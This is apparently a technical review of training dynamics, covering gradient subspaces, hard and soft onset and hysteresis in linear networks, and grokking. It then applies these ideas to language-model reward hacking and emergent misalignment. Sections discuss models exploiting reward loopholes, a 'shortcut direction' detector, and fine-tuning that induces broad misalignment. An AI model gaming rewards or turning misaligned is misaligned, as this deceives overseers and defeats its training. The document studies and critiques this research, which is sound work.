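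### Whether gradient descent happens in a tiny subspace

If the weights are the state, we need to know how many directions training uses. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied this in image classifiers in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. The Hessian had about as many large eigenvalues as there were image classes, and the rest were close to zero. After a short period of training, the gradient lay almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and that subspace changed little over hundreds of steps. In one network, it had ten dimensions out of about 90,000. They suggested that most of the learning might happen in this subspace, provided the loss is nearly linear over a single step.

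Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this suggestion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp directions. From then on, they removed part of every update. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the sharp directions, but it fell as fast as before when they kept only the remaining directions, called the *bulk*. One network had reached a training accuracy of only 53% when they made the switch, so the result was not just an effect of training being nearly finished.

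Most of the gradient can contribute so little when the loss forms a narrow valley. One example, which Song, Ahn and Yun also used, is the loss (1000x² + y²)/2. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99.5% of its length lies in the x direction, but x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss and y for 0.5. Steps in the x direction can therefore remove at most a small part of the loss, and the noise from random batches keeps adding it back. When Song, Ahn and Yun switched to the gradient over all the training examples, with a small learning rate, its alignment with the sharp directions disappeared.

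The same division between the sharp directions and the bulk appears at the edge of stability, where oscillation replaces the noise. The modes that lose stability there are therefore not the ones that reduce the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, may strengthen the division. In a small transformer trained with Adam and momentum, the measured effective learning rate was 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the sharp directions.

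Later work mostly supports them. *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of steps in the sharp directions barely affects training speed, while bulk steps drive it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training on several machines that periodically average their weights. With only the sharp part of each update, the loss stalled or diverged, while the bulk part alone closely matched normal training. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for quadratic losses with very unequal curvatures, sharp steps raise the loss and bulk steps lower it within a range of step sizes.

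The sharp directions still affect training in other ways. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) finds that networks trained only in the bulk from the start often diverge at larger learning rates. A recent reply, *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026), concludes that the sharp directions explain how sharpness changes but not how the loss falls. It derives the lower sharpness under SGD from random movement along these directions. Adding the resulting correction to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness follow that of SGD more closely.

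*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) seems to contradict these results, but it defines the bulk differently, as the directions in which a small change to the initial weights carries through to the final weights at about the same size. It reports that training within the bulk fails unless it includes about 4,000 directions, while training outside the bulk works normally. Since training hardly changes the weights in the bulk directions, we would expect it to fail when restricted to them.

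Given this debate, the few sharpest directions are unlikely to be the modes that govern learning. Learning may still depend on only a few modes, because after ten directions out of 90,000 are removed, the rest could still include a few important ones. Song, Ahn and Yun mention earlier work in which a small image network trained in 15 dimensions without losing accuracy. The experimenters had chosen those dimensions by following the network's training path.

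Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looks for a few important modes in the weight changes. He collects the updates from a short series of training steps, typically 10 to 30, and ranks their main directions by strength. The largest ratio between neighboring strengths marks a gap, and he counts the directions above it as dominant. He finds at most three. Changes in the gap preceded grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay, compared with 1 of 24 without it.

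The count of modes is less convincing than this association. Some ratio between consecutive strengths is always the largest, so the method finds a gap even when the strengths decline smoothly. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the weakest "dominant" direction was only about 12% stronger than the next one, a ratio of about 1.12, while the theory assumes a ratio much greater than one. The count also depended on the optimizer, with one dominant direction under Muon and two under AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) for the same model. Finding only a few strong directions over 10 steps also doesn't show that only a few directions are close to instability.

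### Directional drift in reward hacking

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply the idea of a few dominant directions to harmful behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 math problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of the total change since the start of training. They measured how similar this direction was at steps 20 and 80, with 1 meaning it stayed the same. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run. In a run where the model hacked the reward, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

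They interpret this as the hacking run leaving a stable, low-dimensional path. However, ordinary reinforcement learning in their experiments reached a hacked reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the comparison includes the onset of hacking. The change of direction may just be the weights learning to hack. If later training adds a change at right angles to the first, the similarity falls to 0.8 when the added change is three quarters as long as the first, and to 0.6 when it is one third longer. Neither drop requires an instability. To show that the drift comes first, they would have to measure it before hacking begins.

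Their intervention is better evidence. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of the gradient that lay in those directions. With one direction, the model did not reach the hacked reward within 400 steps, and with five or ten it did not hack the reward before step 200. After two passes through the data, the true reward, measured without the loophole, was above 0.5 in all three cases, compared with zero for ordinary training.

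This shows that restricting the weights to a few directions can delay hacking without preventing useful learning, but not that hacking begins at a threshold. The restriction may only weaken the gradient toward hacking, which would slow its logistic growth. Deng, Huang and colleagues did not compare their clean directions with an equal number of random ones, a test that would show whether the choice of directions matters. They used a single model and describe the work as preliminary.

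### The shortcut direction

Wu and Tang looked for a direction in a model's hidden activations instead of its weights. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the task properly. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence across 60 of the pairs. They used this as the *shortcut direction* and scored each programming attempt by how far its activations lay along it.

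The score separated hacking from other attempts with an AUC of 97.0, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen other attempt about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 51 to 57. Reinforcement learning barely rotated the shortcut direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the direction in the original model. The models could therefore represent shortcuts before they learned to exploit the tests.

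A direction can track a behavior this well without being the mode that lost stability. On the Millennium Bridge, people gripped the balustrades when the swaying was worst. Their grip would have been a good measure of the sway, but it did not make the bridge unstable. Similarly, y in the two-variable example follows x closely, at about −x², but disturbances to y itself fade quickly, so y is not the mode that lost stability.

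Even an intervention that has an effect can be misleading. If we hold y at zero, x still begins to grow at μ = 0, but nothing stops the growth, so controlling y changes how large x becomes without moving the threshold. Holding x at zero prevents this growth from starting.

Wu and Tang's interventions do not settle which role the shortcut direction plays. When they removed the shortcut component from the activations while the model generated its training attempts, hacking fell from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They attribute the remaining hacking to weight changes that bypassed the blocked direction. Reducing the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores lowered hacking further, to 24.9% and 15.1%. But this works by making hacking less rewarding, and a penalty based on any accurate detector could do the same. A penalty based on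 another language model's judgment, which didn't use the direction, reduced hacking to 31.6% and 23.6%.

Researchers could adapt the earlier test, in which they push saved copies of a model toward the new behavior and see whether the push fades. Here they would change the weights slightly to shift the activations along the shortcut direction. They would compare this with equally large shifts in other directions, at different values of a control parameter such as Wu and Tang's cap on correct attempts. If the shortcut direction belongs to the dominant mode, the recovery rate along it should pass through zero as the cap crosses the threshold. Slow recovery alone would not be enough evidence, because a shift along a flat direction would persist at every value of the cap.

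The researchers could then repeat the experiment while blocking any weight changes that move the activations along the shortcut direction. If hacking still took over at the same value of the cap, the direction would only be correlated with the behavior. If hacking no longer took over at any value, but still did when other directions were blocked instead, this would be strong evidence that the shortcut direction belongs to the mode that loses stability.

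## Soft and hard onset in networks that can be solved exactly

The dominant mode is easiest to find in a network simple enough to solve exactly. In such a network, we can also work out whether a change has a soft or hard onset and what it takes to undo it. These questions matter most to people who expect AI systems to fail suddenly.

### The pessimists' worry

One version of the worry is that forecasts based on current trends will miss failure modes that appear only in larger systems. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Machine learning has had its own surprises, such as grokking and GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If larger systems keep producing qualitatively new behavior, they will also fail in new ways. The argument still works if some of these changes are gradual.

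Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts more specifically that some AI system's capabilities will begin to carry over to domains far outside its training, but its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". (Some people also use the phrase for jumps in benchmark scores, as Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* mentions.) He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so good capabilities form an "attractor well" that systems slide into, while nothing equally strong pulls their goals toward ours. He expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, which would create a false sense of security.

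A later review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

Hard onset would give both versions of the worry a precise form, since tests below the threshold would show little and undoing the cause might not undo the change. But neither version includes a control parameter or the claim that a bifurcation will occur, and a system can slide into a well without any old state losing stability.

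### One feature and a weight penalty

Consider a network with L layers, each of which multiplies its input by the same weight w. The data contain one feature of strength 1, meaning that the best overall multiplier is 1. Training minimizes

½(w^L − 1)² + (β/2)Lw²,

where β is now the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is the kind of linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, with a penalty added. The state is w, the control parameter is β, and w^L is the size of the learned feature.

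The layers don't have to start out equal. In gradient flow, the data change the squared weights of any two layers at the same rate, so only the penalty affects the difference between them, which shrinks as e^(−2βt). Once the difference is negligible, a single w describes every layer and obeys

w′ = w^(L−1)(1 − w^L) − βw.

With two layers, this becomes

w′ = (1 − β)w − w³,

which is the soft-onset equation with μ = 1 − β. The unlearned state, w = 0, therefore loses stability as β falls below 1, and the network settles at w = √(1 − β), where the feature has size 1 − β.

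With three layers,

w′ = w(w − w⁴ − β).

When w is small, the data push it up at a rate of w² and the penalty pulls it down at a rate of βw. The penalty is the stronger of the two whenever w is less than about β, so the unlearned state is stable for every positive β. The other steady states satisfy β = w − w⁴. The right-hand side rises from zero at w = 0 to a maximum and returns to zero at w = 1, so there are two solutions whenever β is positive and below the maximum. The larger is the learned state. The smaller is unstable, and w moves to the learned state if it starts above this value and decays to zero if it starts below.

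At the maximum, 4w³ = 1, so the feature has size w³ = 0.25 and β = 0.75w, or about 0.472. Here the learned state meets the unstable one in a saddle-node bifurcation, and neither state exists at larger β. The feature is still a quarter of its full size when the learned state disappears, rather than shrinking to zero as β approaches the threshold.

The learned and unlearned states have equal loss at another special value of β, about 0.397. If we write u for w³ and substitute β = w − w⁴ into the loss, a nonzero state's loss exceeds the unlearned state's by u(½ − u), which is zero at u = 0.5. Between 0.397 and 0.472, the learned state is stable even though the unlearned one has the lower loss. As with the pentagon and the hexagon, the state with the lower loss changes at 0.397, but neither state loses stability there.

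| β | Feature size, two layers | Feature size, three layers, β rising from 0 | Feature size, three layers, β falling from 0.6 | Smallest w from which three layers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | none |

### Losing the feature and getting it back

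There are some warning signs before the three-layer network loses the feature. As β rises, the feature shrinks and small disturbances to the learned state fade more slowly, at a rate of 1.40 at β = 0.3, 0.37 at β = 0.45 and 0.10 at β = 0.47. This is known as critical slowing down. But someone who had tested only up to β = 0.4, where the feature is still at half strength, would have little reason to expect it to vanish before β = 0.5.

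Lowering β alone never restores the lost feature, because the unlearned state remains stable at every lower value of β. This irreversibility is more extreme than in the earlier hard-onset example, where the system returned to rest once μ was low enough.

Even removing the penalty completely may not restore the feature in practice. At β = 0, a small positive w in the three-layer network grows as w′ = w². If the weights have shrunk to 0.00001 when the penalty is removed, they take about 100,000 units of time to reach 0.5. A two-layer network starting from the same weights takes about 11, because its weights grow exponentially. Both networks can in principle recover the feature at β = 0, but an experimenter who watched the three-layer network for a thousand units of time would conclude that the loss was permanent.

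If someone lowers β to 0.1 and also resets each layer's weight to 0.4, the network starts well above the unstable state and quickly relearns the feature. Hysteresis therefore doesn't rule out a repair that changes the weights as well as the control parameter.

### How depth changes the onset

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) discovered this dependence on depth in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They studied linear networks with a weight penalty and random noise in the hidden units, and proved that the lowest achievable loss has no phase transition in plain linear regression, a second-order transition with one hidden layer, and a first-order transition with two or more. The two- and three-layer networks above have one and two hidden layers, respectively. A transition is first-order if the slope of the lowest loss jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps.

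Ziyin and Ueda's definition concerns the best solution, so it places the transition in the three-layer example at 0.397 rather than 0.472. With one hidden layer, the two values coincide. They also proved that the lowest loss cannot jump as the penalty changes in any network of finite depth, including nonlinear ones. When the training loss does jump in experiments, they attribute it to the network having been stuck in a local minimum.

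They had no formula for the critical penalty in deeper networks. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive one for every depth, but their model omits the noise in the hidden units. The derivation above also extends to every depth. The learned state vanishes at a feature size of u = (L − 2)/(2L − 2), and the losses are equal at u = (L − 2)/(L − 1). In both cases, β = u^((L−2)/L)(1 − u).

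| Layers | β where the learned state vanishes | Feature size there | β where the losses are equal | Barrier to learning at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.25 | 0.397 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.385 | 0.33 | 0.272 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.38 | 0.210 | 0.033 |

The last column shows how much higher the loss is at the unstable state than at the unlearned one. A network's loss must rise by this amount before the network can learn. At β = 0.1, this rise is more than sixty times larger with five layers than with three.

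Real data have many features, and Ladewig and colleagues show that each has its own threshold when the directions that matter for predicting the output are also the natural axes of the input data. With three layers, the threshold for a feature of strength s is then 0.472 × s^(4/3). A rising β destroys features of strength 0.3, 0.55 and 0.95 one at a time, at β = 0.095, 0.213 and 0.441. With two layers, the same features fade out at β = 0.3, 0.55 and 0.95. Each transition involves only one feature, however many weights the network has.

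Ziyin and Ueda suggest removing the trap by penalizing a higher power of the weights, which for three layers is the fourth power instead of the square. Near w = 0, the pull toward zero is then proportional to w³, which is weaker than the data's push of w², so a small positive w grows at any penalty strength, though slowly. The hard onset therefore comes from a mismatch between the penalty and the depth, and a designer can change either one.

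### Hysteresis in trained networks

These formulas apply to linear networks, but Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found similar behavior in small nonlinear ones. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 15 units to predict one variable from two others. In one series, they raised β in steps and started each network from the previous network's weights. In the other, they started each network from new random weights. Networks in the first series kept the feature up to a higher β. Near the transition, some of the randomly initialized networks learned the feature and others ended with all their weights near zero.

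The three-layer formula predicts both results. A network in the first series is already in the learned state and stays there until that state vanishes. A new network learns only if its initial weights are above the unstable state. This requires β below about 0.29 if every layer starts at w = 0.3, and below about 0.37 if every layer starts at w = 0.4. Random variation in the initial weights would therefore produce a range of β in which only some networks learn.

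In the experiment, the outcome depended on the starting point. Ersoy and Wiesner didn't trace a full hysteresis loop, because they didn't lower β again in networks that had lost the feature. Each network also trained for a fixed number of epochs, so some of the new networks may have been learning slowly rather than being in a stable unlearned state.

They also raised β in a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers. They found four abrupt changes in accuracy in addition to the one where the network stopped learning anything. This suggests that a series of transitions can occur in more realistic networks, though they did not test whether these changes depend on history.

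### How noise blurs a threshold

In gradient flow, a network can never climb out of a valley in the loss, but in SGD the errors from random batches sometimes push the weights uphill. The simplest model treats these errors as heat with a temperature T proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average time to cross a barrier of height ΔE then follows the *Arrhenius law* from chemistry,

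τ = τ₀e^(ΔE/T),

where τ₀ is a much shorter time set by the curvature of the landscape. If a network needs 100τ₀ to escape at one temperature, it needs 10,000τ₀ at half that temperature.

In the three-layer network, the barrier to learning is 0.0005 at β = 0.1, 0.014 at β = 0.3 and 0.035 at β = 0.4. Suppose an experimenter trains many unlearned networks at each of several values of β, with T = 0.001, for 10,000τ₀. If we treat τ₀ as constant, 97% learn the feature at β = 0.25, 21% at β = 0.275 and 1% at β = 0.3.

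No state gains or loses stability near β = 0.27, where half of the networks learn, although a plot of these shares would look like a slightly blurred threshold there. Doubling the noise moves the halfway point to 0.33, and making the runs ten times longer moves it to 0.29. A threshold at which a state loses stability would not move when the runs got longer.

Noise affects soft onset less. In the two-layer network, the feature size at β = 1 should be exactly zero without noise. With T = 0.001, it averages about 0.015, so noise rounds off the corner in the graph without moving it far.

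Ziyin and Ueda observed the predicted difference between networks with one hidden layer and networks with more. They started the networks near w = 0 and added random noise to gradient descent. With one hidden layer, the loss fell steadily, though slowly at first. With more hidden layers, the loss rose slightly over a long period and then dropped sharply, as expected if the network had to climb a barrier first.

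However, noise from random batches, unlike added noise, cannot move the three-layer network away from the unlearned state if it is exactly there, at w = 0. Each example's contribution to the gradient of one layer is multiplied by the weights of the other two. At w = 0, every contribution is therefore zero, and so is the batch noise, whatever the batch size.

### Escape times in a trapped network

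Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to measure escape directly. They trained three-layer linear networks on data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap a network, they trained it with a penalty large enough to remove the weaker feature, then reduced the penalty.

Networks with random initial weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The trapped networks learned the weaker feature suddenly, after about 5,500 epochs. When Ersoy and Wiesner started from networks that had lost both features, the total delay was over 10,000 epochs. The starting state alone changed the learning time by a factor of several hundred.

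They then varied the learning rate to test the Arrhenius law, which predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate. Across five learning rates, with 50 random seeds each, a straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit).

This fit is not decisive evidence of a barrier, because lower learning rates slow down almost any process, with or without one. If the escape time had been inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would still have given an R² of 0.91. The measured fit is better, but with five points it favors a barrier only modestly.

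The size and direction of the barrier are harder to reconcile with the theory. For a feature of strength 0.8, the thresholds above shrink by a factor of 0.8^(4/3), so the learned state vanishes at β = 0.351 and the two states have equal loss at β = 0.295. Ersoy and Wiesner state that they ran the trapping experiment at β = 0.32. At that value, both states are stable, but the loss is lower without the weaker feature. The barrier is about 0.028 for learning the feature and 0.009 for losing it, so noise should favor losing it. Ersoy and Wiesner instead treat the state with both features as the global minimum.

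One caption gives β as 0.03, which would make the learned state the better one. But the barrier would then be only about 0.00002, so a long wait would need a different explanation.

Their own estimate of the barrier at β = 0.32 is 0.003, but it uses a feature size of 0.41 for the unstable state, when the size that satisfies their equation is about 0.093. The slope of their Arrhenius plot gives a barrier of 0.15, which they attribute to the network's many other directions. In the standard formula, however, those directions multiply the waiting time by a factor that doesn't depend on T, so they would shift the line up or down without making it steeper. An error in converting the learning rate to a temperature would change the slope, so it could account for some of the discrepancy.

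Another problem is that hidden units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero get no gradient, and therefore no noise, from any batch, so they cannot start to carry the weaker feature. Small leftover weights would be enough to avoid this, but at β = 0.32 and the stated learning rate of 0.08, the penalty shrinks them by about 2.6% per step. The trapped networks trained for about 44,000 steps before they escaped, and nothing measurable should have remained by then. The long delays were observed, but batch noise acting like heat does not fully explain how the networks escaped.

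### Whether grokking crosses a barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking is an escape of this kind, in which a network stays in a poor state until noise moves it into a better one. Their main experiment doesn't start networks from random weights, as is usual for grokking, and their randomly initialized networks learned almost at once. The experiment shows that a barrier could cause a long delay, but not that such a barrier exists in ordinary grokking.

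Ersoy and Wiesner came closer to grokking in a second experiment, with only 25 training examples and a penalty of β = 0.0025. A trapped network had a low training error and a higher test error for about 1,500 epochs, and then the test error fell sharply. The training error fell at the same time, whereas in ordinary grokking the network has already fitted its training data by then. They point out that their linear network cannot memorize noisy examples, and argue that memorization may not be essential to grokking.

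A barrier is unlikely to have caused this delay. By the formula above, it would be only about 0.00000001 high for a feature of strength 0.8. The stated batch size of 64 also exceeded the number of training examples, so unless some examples were drawn repeatedly, each step would have used all of them, leaving no batch noise to drive an escape. Slow departure from a nearly flat region could produce the same curve.

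Other researchers disagree about whether there is a barrier in more standard grokking experiments. Ersoy and Wiesner recount that Rubin and colleagues compared grokking to a first-order phase transition with an entropy barrier. At such a barrier, a network has to find one of the few routes to the generalizing solution among a vast number of other weight settings, but it doesn't have to climb to a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues looked for an entropy barrier and found none. They proposed that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass, which keeps settling very slowly after it has cooled too fast to reach its equilibrium arrangement.

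These proposals predict different responses to noise. Researchers could copy a network during the flat period before generalization, double the batch size, and continue training at the same learning rate, which would halve T. If the network has to cross a barrier in the loss, an average wait of 100τ₀ becomes 10,000τ₀. At a pure entropy barrier, the wait only about doubles, because the network explores at half the speed. If the network is just moving slowly downhill with no barrier, the wait hardly changes.

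If a network generalizes by escaping over a single barrier, escape is equally likely at every moment, so the standard deviation of waiting times across identical copies should be about as large as the average wait. If the copies are moving slowly downhill, they should all generalize at about the same time. In a glass-like process, the internal measurements should keep changing throughout the flat period, but more slowly the longer it has lasted. The strictest test would be to train on all the examples at once with very small steps. This approximates gradient flow, which cannot cross a barrier in the loss, so a network that still grokked would have done so without crossing one.

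## Whether language models show hysteresis

A three-layer linear network that has lost a feature does not regain it when the weight penalty returns to its old value. Nobody can solve a language model exactly, so testing for hysteresis in one requires training copies of the model along different histories and comparing the final models.

### What a fair test requires

For emergent misalignment, a natural control parameter is the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data. Researchers could train one copy of a model on only harmful answers and another on only safe answers. They would then train both copies on the same mixture, say 30% harmful, with the same settings, until neither changes further. They would repeat this for other mixtures. If there is hysteresis, the two copies would settle into different behavior over a range of mixtures.

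The mixtures matter because hysteresis is visible only between the extremes. In the hard-onset example, the state depends on history only when μ is between −1/4 and 0. An experimenter who switched μ back and forth between −0.3 and 0.1 would find the same two states every time and might conclude that history didn't matter. Training on purely harmful data and then on purely safe data could miss hysteresis in the same way.

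The test also needs questions unrelated to the training data, where the data don't determine the model's answers. On questions like those in the training data, a well-fitted model gives harmful answers 30% of the time whatever its history.

Both copies also need enough training to settle. Suppose they are heading to the same long-run state, and the gap between them shrinks by 0.5% per step. After 200 steps, 37% of the gap remains, and after 1,000 steps less than 1% does. An experimenter who stopped at 200 steps would mistake unfinished learning for a lasting effect of history. Many fine-tuning runs also lower the learning rate to zero by the end. With a linear decline over 200 steps, 61% of the gap would remain, and the curves would look flat only because the updates had become tiny. Near a threshold, critical slowing down makes settling take even longer. Extending the runs would show whether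 the gap keeps shrinking or levels off.

A gap can persist indefinitely without a threshold. Trained networks have many flat directions, and further training that doesn't push the weights along them leaves the weights where earlier training put them. The gap's size should then vary smoothly with the length of the earlier training. If there are two stable states instead, the copies should fall into two groups, depending on which side of the unstable state between them they started from.

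### Traces of training order

Some dependence on order is unavoidable. Take one small step of gradient descent on data source A and then one on source B, and compare the result with the reverse order. The weights differ by approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on each source. The difference arises because the first step changes the point at which the second gradient applies. For example, let A pull a single weight toward 0 and B pull it toward 1, both with curvature 1, and let η = 0.1. From a start at 0.5, the order A then B ends at 0.505 and the reverse order at 0.495. Each loss has only one minimum, so there is no second stable state involved.

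Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for this difference in four language models. Given two trained copies, he used the formula to guess which source each had seen first, and was right in 92% of cases, against 50% by chance. But the difference faded with further training, as it would in the one-weight example, where every later step shared by both copies shrinks the gap by 10%. A measurable memory of training order is therefore weak evidence of hysteresis.

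Larger differences in history can affect how a model responds to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) started with a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, that had trained on 49 billion tokens. One branch then trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on as many tokens of safety data. Both branches went through identical fine-tuning, with three random seeds, but still diverged during the same later preference training.

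This design compares two training histories that end with the same data, so it meets two of the three requirements. The third is unresolved because the branches might have converged with more training. The effect appeared only when the safety data came last, and it nearly disappeared as that final stretch shrank to a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. Both findings are consistent with a trace that later training gradually overwrites.

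### Two routes to the same setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran the experiment closest to a formal hysteresis test. The experiment used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The DPO setting β qualifies as a control parameter because the experimenter chooses it and holds it fixed.

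One route trained the model at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained it at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen compared the two routes by how much more probable the model made right answers than wrong ones on a few fixed test items, averaged over five seeds.

| Test items | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 |
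| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 |

He calls this hysteresis and compares it to work hardening in metals. For logic, the effect went in the same direction in all five seeds, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the logic score comes from only three items.

A bigger problem is that the second route had twice as much training. Pollanen treats the extra training as making the poor result more striking, but 400 steps of preference training may damage the model's logic more than 200 steps do, whatever the value of β. A third route with β = 0.01 for all 400 steps would separate hysteresis from the effect of longer training. He also did not show that the model had settled by the end of either route.

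The role of β adds to this doubt. If people prefer one answer to another a share s of the time, DPO eventually shifts the log-odds between the two answers by ln(s/(1 − s))/β from their starting value, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Early in training, under plain gradient descent, a larger β instead moves the model further, because the first gradients are proportional to β. Pollanen describes larger values as stronger pressure on the model, which fits the early phase. But hysteresis is a claim about long-run states, and results from the early phase are a poor guide to them.

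### Cycling a model between harmful and safe advice

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when emergent misalignment comes and goes repeatedly. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer they generated with GPT-4o. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and in other runs on safe, then risky, then safe answers. Each phase lasted about 700 steps.

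Rao and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights whose *rank* limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. They used a single rank-1 adapter in one setting and rank-32 adapters throughout the model in the other.

To measure misalignment, they asked eight harmless questions unrelated to the training data and sampled 50 answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

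The first results seemed to show that the model's behavior depended strongly on its training history. Training on risky answers quickly made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 safe examples, less than 1% of the dataset, were enough to realign it. After that, training on the same risky answers no longer misaligned it.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, training on risky answers could misalign the realigned model again, so its apparent immunity had depended on the difference in length. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

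In their abstract, they go further and say that rapid realignment itself largely disappears once lengths match. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead interprets the results as showing that the matched safe answers still realigned the model, but the repair no longer lasted. This fits their own description of the matched runs, where they report a trend of realignment soon after the lengths were matched.

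The length-matched result removes one piece of evidence for hysteresis, but it doesn't rule hysteresis out. The experiment alternated between all-risky and all-safe data, and a system with a hard onset would also switch back and forth under that treatment. Researchers would need to repeat the cycle with mixtures of risky and safe answers to learn whether there is a range in which both behaviors are stable.

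The study also lacks error bars, repeated seeds and significance tests, as Nadaf points out. It tests one model on only eight questions, a small number even with many answers to each. The judge's cutoffs could make a gradual change look like a jump, as other coarse metrics do. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt that found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Turns in the adapter weights

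Rao and colleagues also checked an earlier claim about the weights. According to them, Turner and colleagues (2025) identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. If such a transition marked the onset of misalignment, researchers could use it to help find a threshold without relying on a judge.

For each training step, Rao and colleagues compared the directions from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. These directions are opposite if the adapter is moving in a straight line and the same if it has turned back. The rank-1 adapter made one sudden turn near step 200 of the first risky phase, but this turn did not correspond to the rate of misaligned answers. In the later phases, the adapter oscillated repeatedly instead of turning once, even though the model's behavior changed in those phases too.

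As printed, however, that last comparison is between the path of the rank-1 adapter and the behavior of the model with rank-32 adapters, which weakens it. Rao and colleagues do report similarly inconsistent signals in both settings. A change in the direction the weights move during training would not establish a threshold in any case, because a network following a curved valley in the loss also changes direction.

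### Predictable spread and quick repair

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment from narrow data is ordinary generalization. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the average harmful training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning.

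The −0.73 figure uses the layer with the best result for each model, so it is somewhat optimistic, but the pattern appeared in many layers. Format also mattered, since rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

These results concern where misalignment spreads and leave open whether it would persist. Predictability also isn't evidence against a bifurcation, since the formula for the Millennium Bridge predicts its critical number of walkers. But the results suggest an explanation for incomplete repair that doesn't require hysteresis. If the effect of training fades with distance, safe examples may have little influence on prompts far from them, so misbehavior on those prompts could survive.

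OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. This counts against a strong form of hysteresis, in which the misaligned state persists until training moves back well past the point where misalignment began. It is only a partial test because the repair added new data instead of returning to an earlier data mixture.

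A repaired model may also behave well while retaining some of the change. Nadaf notes that OpenAI's researchers thought harmless data from another domain mainly suppressed the misalignment instead of reversing it. One way to check is to train the repaired model on the harmful data again. As in the logistic example, a behavior takes over sooner if it starts out more common, so if the repaired model relearns misalignment faster than a fresh one, it still retains something from the first round. That alone wouldn't establish two stable states, since the repair may just have been too short.

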